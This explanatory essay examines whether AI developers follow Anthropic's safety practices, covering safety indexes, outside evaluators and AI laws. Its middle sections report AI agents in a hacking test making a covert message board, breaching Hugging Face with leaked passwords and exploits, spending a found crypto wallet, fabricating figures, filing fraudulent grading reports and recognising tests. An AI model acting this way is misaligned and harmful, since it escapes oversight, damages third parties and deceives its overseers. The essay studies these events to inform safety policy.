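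Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, and xAI published a model card within weeks. This looks like the kind of public pressure Amodei describes. But new European duties for AI developers took effect in the same weeks, so xAI may have been responding to the law.

Publishing a report on time costs little money. OpenAI went a little further in May 2025, when it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the hub as a public page of test results, such as how often models invent facts. OpenAI said it would update the page after launch.

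Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, didn't expect competition between companies to fix the problem. In April 2025 he called for a minimum testing period for frontier models, and two weeks later he warned against relying on a race to the top. In the invented example of the two firms, a common waiting period would eliminate the sales a careful firm loses by releasing later. It wouldn't guarantee good tests, but it would remove the main reason to skip them.

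### How the companies compared in mid-2026

The fullest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents, sent each company a survey and asked seven experts to grade the companies in six subjects. The experts graded only subjects they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six subject grades, with an A worth 4.0 and a C worth 2.0.

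| Company | Testing grade | Strength the institute noted | Safety framework | Public risk report | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Tests for AI research ability and scheming | Yes | Yes | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | Broad tests and strong outside testing | Yes | No | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Framework now covers misalignment and internal use | Yes | No | 2.01 (C) |
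| Meta | D+ | Rewards for outsiders who find catastrophic flaws | Yes | No | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | Some safety research built into products | No | No | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | More open than its peers about misalignment | No | No | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | D− | None | Yes | No | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | None | No | No | 0.47 (F) |

Scheming means that a model hides its real aims from its developers. The risk-report column shows the position in early 2026 and doesn't come from the index. At that time, Williams and Freund found no other frontier developer explaining its decisions about internal models in as structured a way as Anthropic did.

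Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for testing, but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a wider set of tests and used more varied outside testers. Anthropic's overall lead comes from the other subjects, above all governance, where it got a B and OpenAI a C. Anthropic's two closest rivals match it on testing, which is what its argument is mainly about.

The trend gives less support to the idea of a race to the top. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four fell, three stayed level and only Meta rose. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means little, because its score was only 0.02 short of a C+ and the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since the last edition. xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to dismiss. The company published nothing about its models' ability to do AI research, had no procedure linking a dangerous test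 result to a decision about release, and for the first time didn't return the survey.

Google has expanded its framework, but the institute couldn't tell which body inside the company could stop a release over executives' objections. Meta published a more detailed framework, but the company discouraged staff from speaking up by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Chinese developers are the hardest to judge. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek hadn't published safety frameworks, and only Z.ai answered the survey. Chinese regulation puts less emphasis on publishing documents, so these companies may test more than outsiders can see. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model when *Nature* printed a paper on it in September 2025, eight months after the model's release.

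The index has other weaknesses. The institute had to assume that company reports were truthful. It also campaigns on AI risk, and companies earn credit on two of the ten information-sharing indicators by answering its survey and by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group where Anthropic's critic Nathan Calvin works. The overall score is a poor measure of testing because it also covers privacy, whistleblowing and military sales, so the grades for the separate subjects are more useful.

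Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a much wider group of organisations and finds a similar trend. Work on responsible AI is growing, but unevenly and more slowly than companies are adopting AI.

### What the latest system cards add

The index predates the newest models. Anthropic linked to a system card when it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a new set of alignment tests, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that these results have limits, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

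OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models (Fortune, 2026). Reading this reasoning is one of the main ways developers catch misbehaviour. The finding has no advertising value, so publishing it is good evidence of candour.

Testing time is the hardest thing to compare because developers don't report it in a common way. For example, the six weeks before the Mythos Preview system card included finishing the model as well as testing it. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act on its own as subjects of its tests, but the list doesn't show how thoroughly it tests each one.

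One of the five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for safety to be "a universal practice backstopped by law". Judging by the index, the industry is far from that goal. Five of the nine companies had published a framework, and the institute gave failing grades to three: xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral.

The wording of the goal, like Amodei's recent calls for legislation, implies that setting an example isn't enough. In the report's foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, accepts that the company controls some outcomes directly but needs partners and governments to achieve others.

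### Why outside testers get so little time

The complaints of 2025 continued a year later. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, some outside testers said they now got days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a usage limit.

Suppose a hypothetical test has 500 tasks, the model needs ten attempts at each to give a reliable result, and each attempt takes half an hour. Run one at a time, the attempts would take 2,500 hours. If the connection allows 20 at once, they take 125 hours, or just over five days nonstop. If three groups share the connection equally, each needs more than two weeks. A group with only five days has to drop two-thirds of the tasks or make fewer attempts at each, and either makes it easier to miss a rare but dangerous ability.

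Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models. A client asked it for a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal would have to buy these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including computing.

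Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks the windows are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator can't insist on another week, and one that embarrasses a developer may worry about getting access to its next model. Chan didn't give an example of a company punishing a critic this way, but testers who fear it may still soften their conclusions, and a reader of the system card can't tell whether they did.

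More time for testing before release would solve only part of this problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important threshold, because a misaligned model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Checking for such harm would require outsiders to work inside a company for months, as embedded evaluators do.

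### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A rival has less reason than a small evaluator to soften its criticism of a developer's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. They relaxed some of the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter to make problems easier to find.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or planning attacks. But o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models on many of the tests. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users or went along with their delusions.

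OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On questions designed to get a model to invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong. The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but o3 and o4-mini resisted some kinds of jailbreak better.

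The findings were valuable because each company published some that were unflattering to itself. The exchange is one of the better examples of developers raising standards voluntarily, since no law required it and no accident had prompted it. Neither company risked much, though, because all the models were already on sale and the exchange couldn't delay a launch. Competition also limited their cooperation. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

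### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's largest changes came after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in July 2026. The models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

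- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that should have been working separately began to use the service as a message board.
- On 26 May an agent made Artifactory pass its requests to the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't understand its significance.
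- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one.
- From 10 to 12 July agents found leaked Hugging Face passwords online, shared them and used previously unknown flaws to take control of servers.
- On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and two days later it announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July.

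The design of the test contributed to the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for ways to cheat. Many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had found the right answer, because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they got it.

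OpenAI already had a system that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these tests. The system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute's index, published that month, had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before they were widely used inside the company.

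### The training pause

In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and paused its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. Anthropic's biology classifiers add about 1%, but they run on customers' requests, while most of OpenAI's new monitoring covers training and tests.

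Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.25% of OpenAI's revenue for the previous quarter. The delay to its research must have cost more, though OpenAI gave no figure.

OpenAI gave two reasons: the breach, and early evidence that Astra, then still unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI had slowed work on Astra on 7 August because of that evidence and told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic's example helped to produce that framework, this is the best case so far of a safety practice spreading to a rival and leading it to accept a serious cost. But the breach and the evidence about Astra came within weeks of each other, so nobody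 can say whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure not to pause. Liu (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that investors were comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. This pressure makes the pause look more sincere. Some sceptics thought instead that "safety" could be an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily rule this out, but the explanation Altman gave was unflattering to the company. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

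Work on OpenAI's products continued, so the pause affected future models rather than current sales. In September, OpenAI went further and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic didn't follow at first. It maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it announced a six-week training delay of its own. OpenAI took this expensive step first, and its own accident explains the timing of its pause better than anything Anthropic had done. The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic was copying OpenAI.

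### The 19 published cases

OpenAI did not disclose everything at first. Starting in mid-May, its agents had also taken over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers documented this, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI said it chose not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that agents had reached a dozen more websites. The agents had requested one Vanderbilt University page tens of thousands of times, which left a user's access key in a public log.

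On 16 September OpenAI published six new safety incidents and a procedure for reporting more. Under the procedure, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI will publish straightforward incidents within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex ones, usually involving other companies, can take longer. An employee who thinks an incident should be public can appeal to senior leaders.

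By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. They include the following:

- A model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning questioned several times whether this was ethical.
- A model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task.
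- A model looked for leaked passwords in public code, failed to get the company earnings it needed, and made up the figures.
- A model whose job was to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

These cases are embarrassing, and several would probably never have come out otherwise. They also show that OpenAI is slower to find problems than to report them. The cryptocurrency payment happened on 26 June, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the public learned of it in October. The new deadlines cover only the time between discovery and disclosure. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, when the monitoring was much narrower, so the delay in finding problems may shrink.

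The law explains little of this directly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events. OpenAI had maintained that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the company had signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. That duty may apply more clearly to the Hugging Face breach than to the smaller cases. The immediate causes were the breach and then the press reports. The prospect of new laws may have helped, since Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would inform regulation.

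Other developers also disclosed failures that summer. In July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and in August it published a fuller report that blamed much of the trouble on operational mistakes and impossible tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. In early August, Meta revealed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The order of these disclosures suggests that OpenAI's announcement made the others look harder or made silence riskier, so good practice may have spread from OpenAI to Anthropic.

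Until the companies share common criteria, the number of cases each has published is a poor way to rank them, because the company that searches most thoroughly will often look the least safe. OpenAI's total rose partly because it went back through old records with better monitoring, and a developer that never searches its records will have nothing to report. OpenAI has proposed working with other developers and regulators on common criteria.

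## Outside evaluators and the quality of Anthropic's own testing

Anthropic's testing is worth copying only if it works. In October 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low, but found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment. Anthropic had just begun letting METR staff work inside the company. A month later OpenAI signed narrower agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

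### The argument METR examined

Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misaligned models as "low" in the report, up from "very low".

The eight claims behind this rating vary in strength. Anthropic argued that its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. But if a model were misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing, Anthropic thought its protections were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

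Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They therefore judged Anthropic's reasoning but did not independently test its models.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. They believed this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

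The reason for the low rating matters, because a rating that depends on a model's limited ability may not hold for the next release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned without anyone knowing, a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, and a 1% chance that the model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. The total risk is 5% × 40% × 1%, or one in 5,000. If the next model is no better aligned or guarded, but the last figure rises to 50%, the risk becomes one in 100.

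Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic had also admitted several of the weaknesses in its own report. It wrote that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believed, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought. These admissions count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't make its tests better at finding these problems.

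### Whether the testing keeps pace

Models now score so high on Anthropic's best tests of whether a model can do AI research on its own that the tests can no longer measure further progress well. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before.

METR disagreed with part of that assessment too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress.

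METR says that one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute made quick progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which also suggests that a new team can soon find flaws that earlier testing missed.

Anthropic found some of its own mistakes late, including the eleven-month gap in its biology classifiers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists others that the company disclosed in August. Anthropic had trained a model directly on examples of misaligned behaviour during a production run, let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored, and exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. The last mistake can make later testing less reliable, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write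 whatever reasoning scores well.

These are failures of routine operations, and more staff and better checklists could prevent many of them. METR's main criticism is harder to address, because it isn't clear that anybody knows how to rule out misalignment in a very capable model. Rivals that copied Anthropic's methods would have the same problem and would probably make their own operational mistakes.

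Much of this evidence exists only because Anthropic published it or let outsiders look for it. The company has shared unredacted drafts of its risk reports with METR since at least 2025. That year it rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 in March. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Both times, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the reviews seem to have had some effect.

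Rivals would therefore do better to copy Anthropic's habit of inviting criticism than its particular tests. Inviting criticism is also more uncomfortable, since a company that accepts a critical review gives its competitors something to quote.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only finished models would have missed the problems that led to the Hugging Face breach. A misaligned model could also corrupt the training of its successor before anyone outside the company could test it. Some risks depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

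Under Amodei's September pledge, embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to get access close to an employee's.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-member METR team equipment and workspace. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to the team's members as they would to colleagues.

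Under the publication rules, which Sizov also quotes, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it could have vetoed the October review. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified.

Even with high access, outside evaluators may be unable to publish much of their evidence. METR's first assessment with such access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a broader right than the one announced in October. The evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had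 found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is a reasonable motive for a company that wants AI development to slow down, but a company protecting its commercial lead would remove the same information. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw all the evidence were very uncertain about what it meant. But METR could at least tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, which they couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own report.

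### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that has more users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though it argues that the money should come from governments or a common fund. Neither source of funding exists yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

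That is about $200 million a year for Anthropic, or 0.3% of its operating costs at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic and its largest rivals can therefore easily afford it, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue couldn't.

The conflict of interest is a bigger problem. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to choose evaluators that do no other significant business with them. Accenture fails that condition. Companies pay their own financial auditors too, but those auditors follow established rules, whereas there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

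METR is close to the companies it evaluates in a different way. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that ordinary auditing rules would probably make METR withdraw, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

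He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The loss of the veto answers part of the complaint, and METR's willingness to publish critical reviews counts against the suspicion that friendship has silenced it. The objection about authority still stands. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic volunteered and could presumably end the arrangement. Six people among 5,300 employees also can't watch everything, so they depend on staff to tell them where to look.

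### How OpenAI and others responded

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. Within a week, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also called publicly for embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

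OpenAI signed agreements about nine weeks after Altman's promise, only a month behind Anthropic's start with METR. Safety frameworks had spread more slowly.

Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, which makes it one of the clearest cases of imitation so far. But rivals had other reasons to act. Incidents with runaway agents over the summer had increased demand for outside checks, and companies including Anthropic had signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators. When OpenAI announced its agreements, it presented them as meeting the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

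The practice wasn't entirely new to Google, Meta and OpenAI either. They had joined Anthropic in a METR pilot in February and March 2026, which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that, with a few noted exceptions, none of the four redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Some of what followed in the autumn may have come from METR's efforts as much as Anthropic's example.

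OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with that of Apollo Research, which will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Meant to be ongoing | Four months |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
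| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Talking to staff | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Apollo can't publish what it learns this way unless OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule on conversations could still be a serious obstacle, because employees often know about undocumented problems.

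METR's assignment at OpenAI looks more demanding. It will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed, and will choose its own priorities within that run. The Hugging Face breach makes training a sensible place to look. The third evaluator, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement resembles contract work. He considers all four evaluators, including Transluce, good choices, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

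The heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft have called for outside evaluators, but those calls are much weaker evidence than a signed agreement. To sign one, a company has to decide which evaluators to admit, when they start and what they may see, and those details determine how much it gives up.

### Telling imitation from a token gesture

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that placing outside evaluators inside a company "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings when making decisions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, makes a similar point about expertise and repeatable tests. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

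These warnings and the open letter's conditions suggest some ways to judge the next agreements:

| | A rival is following | A token gesture |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those in training or used only inside the company | Only finished models |
| Choice of questions | The evaluator can pursue what it finds | The company approves each question |
| Bad results | The public learns of them, with redactions marked | Only the company's researchers see them |
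| Evaluators | Several, with no other large contracts from the company | One important customer or supplier |
| After the first project | The company renews or widens access | The evaluators leave and nobody replaces them |
| Effect on decisions | The company delays or changes something it wanted to do | The findings never affect a launch or training run |

OpenAI has gone well beyond a token gesture on the first row and, in METR's case, partly on the second. It has chosen several evaluators, and at least two will publish their findings. It hasn't yet had time to pass the last two tests.

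Anthropic hasn't clearly postponed a model because outside evaluators objected to it, either. It delayed its next training run less than four weeks after METR's November assessments, but there is no public evidence that METR's findings prompted the decision. Hiring evaluators costs a large developer very little compared with postponing a model over their objections, so a rival that postponed one for that reason would be copying the expensive part of Anthropic's approach.

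Apollo's project is an early test of whether OpenAI will keep Altman's original pledge. The project's four months will end in mid-March 2027 if they began when OpenAI signed the agreements. OpenAI would come much closer to fulfilling the pledge if it extended the project and let Apollo use what employees tell it. If OpenAI lets the project end after two heavily redacted reports, Mowshowitz will seem right to suspect that the company is backing away from the pledge.

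## Laws and agreements that make rivals follow

Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably let their arrangements with outside evaluators lapse, because no American law requires them to give evaluators access. California, New York and the European Union require some other safety practices, but the American laws mainly require developers to publish what they do and don't require anyone to delay a model. The companies say they can't slow down much unless their rivals do too.

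### How a common rule changes the choice

In the invented two-firm example, testing cost a firm 2. With the long delay, a firm that tested also lost 10 in sales to a rival that skipped the tests, so both skipped them. A law can change this by imposing the same waiting period on both firms or by fining a firm that skips the tests.

If no firm may sell a model until two months after finishing its training, skipping the tests gets nobody to market sooner, and the 10 in lost sales disappears. A firm that skips still saves 2, but it loses 2 in goodwill and suffers 3 in expected harm, so both firms test even without a fine.

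A fine would have to exceed 7 to have the same effect, or 14 if the regulator had only a 50% chance of catching the firm.

California's fines are tiny by this standard. SB 53, its AI safety law, has civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes between July and September 2026. If the nine-week Mythos delay cost the company 1% of its sales, it gave up 80 times the maximum fine. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $1 billion on the $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026, more than the delay would have cost even at 10% of sales.

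### What the rules require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
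|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers of the most capable models, whatever their revenue |
| Testing | The developer assesses catastrophic risks by its own methods | Much the same | Tests to a set standard, normally with outside evaluators |
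| Publication | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework and similar reports | Mostly confidential reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

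The American laws apply to models trained with more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than a tenth of that is risky enough for its strictest duties.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework, update it every year and send its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. The developer also has to follow its framework. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a developer with weak tests can comply by describing them honestly.

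*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. AI changes so fast that detailed rules may soon be useless, but waiting could leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that the state can use to write better rules later. The report also recommends that California strengthen its ability to check what companies tell it. Several contributors have since joined AI companies or the state agency that receives companies' reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

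The EU code requires more testing but gives the public less information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The leading Chinese developers did not sign.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, and must show in some other way that it complies. This is a big advantage of a law over another company's example. Meta could ignore Anthropic's policy for 17 months at no legal risk, but refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt it from the Act.

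### The first evidence of compliance

Large American developers could comply with much of SB 53 quickly because they already had safety frameworks. Anthropic responded by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, says the new framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

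A law against breaking published safety frameworks may encourage developers to promise less in those frameworks and make their more ambitious promises in documents the state can't enforce. The legally binding promises become more reliable, but they may be weaker than what developers had already promised voluntarily.

SB 53 holds companies to safety frameworks they write themselves, so compliance can depend on how vaguely a company words its rules, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the requirement as applying only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

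SB 53 is also designed for disasters. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says the law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Near misses like this are some of the best evidence about future disasters, so a law meant to collect evidence should probably cover more of them.

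California has pursued OpenAI over the breach anyway. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He alleges that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

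The court hasn't decided whether he is right. But the prospect of such lawsuits may make careless testing more expensive than a $1 million fine would. The lawsuits also cover tests done before a model goes on sale, which is where OpenAI's failure occurred.

### How the companies lobbied

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for major changes, then told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it.

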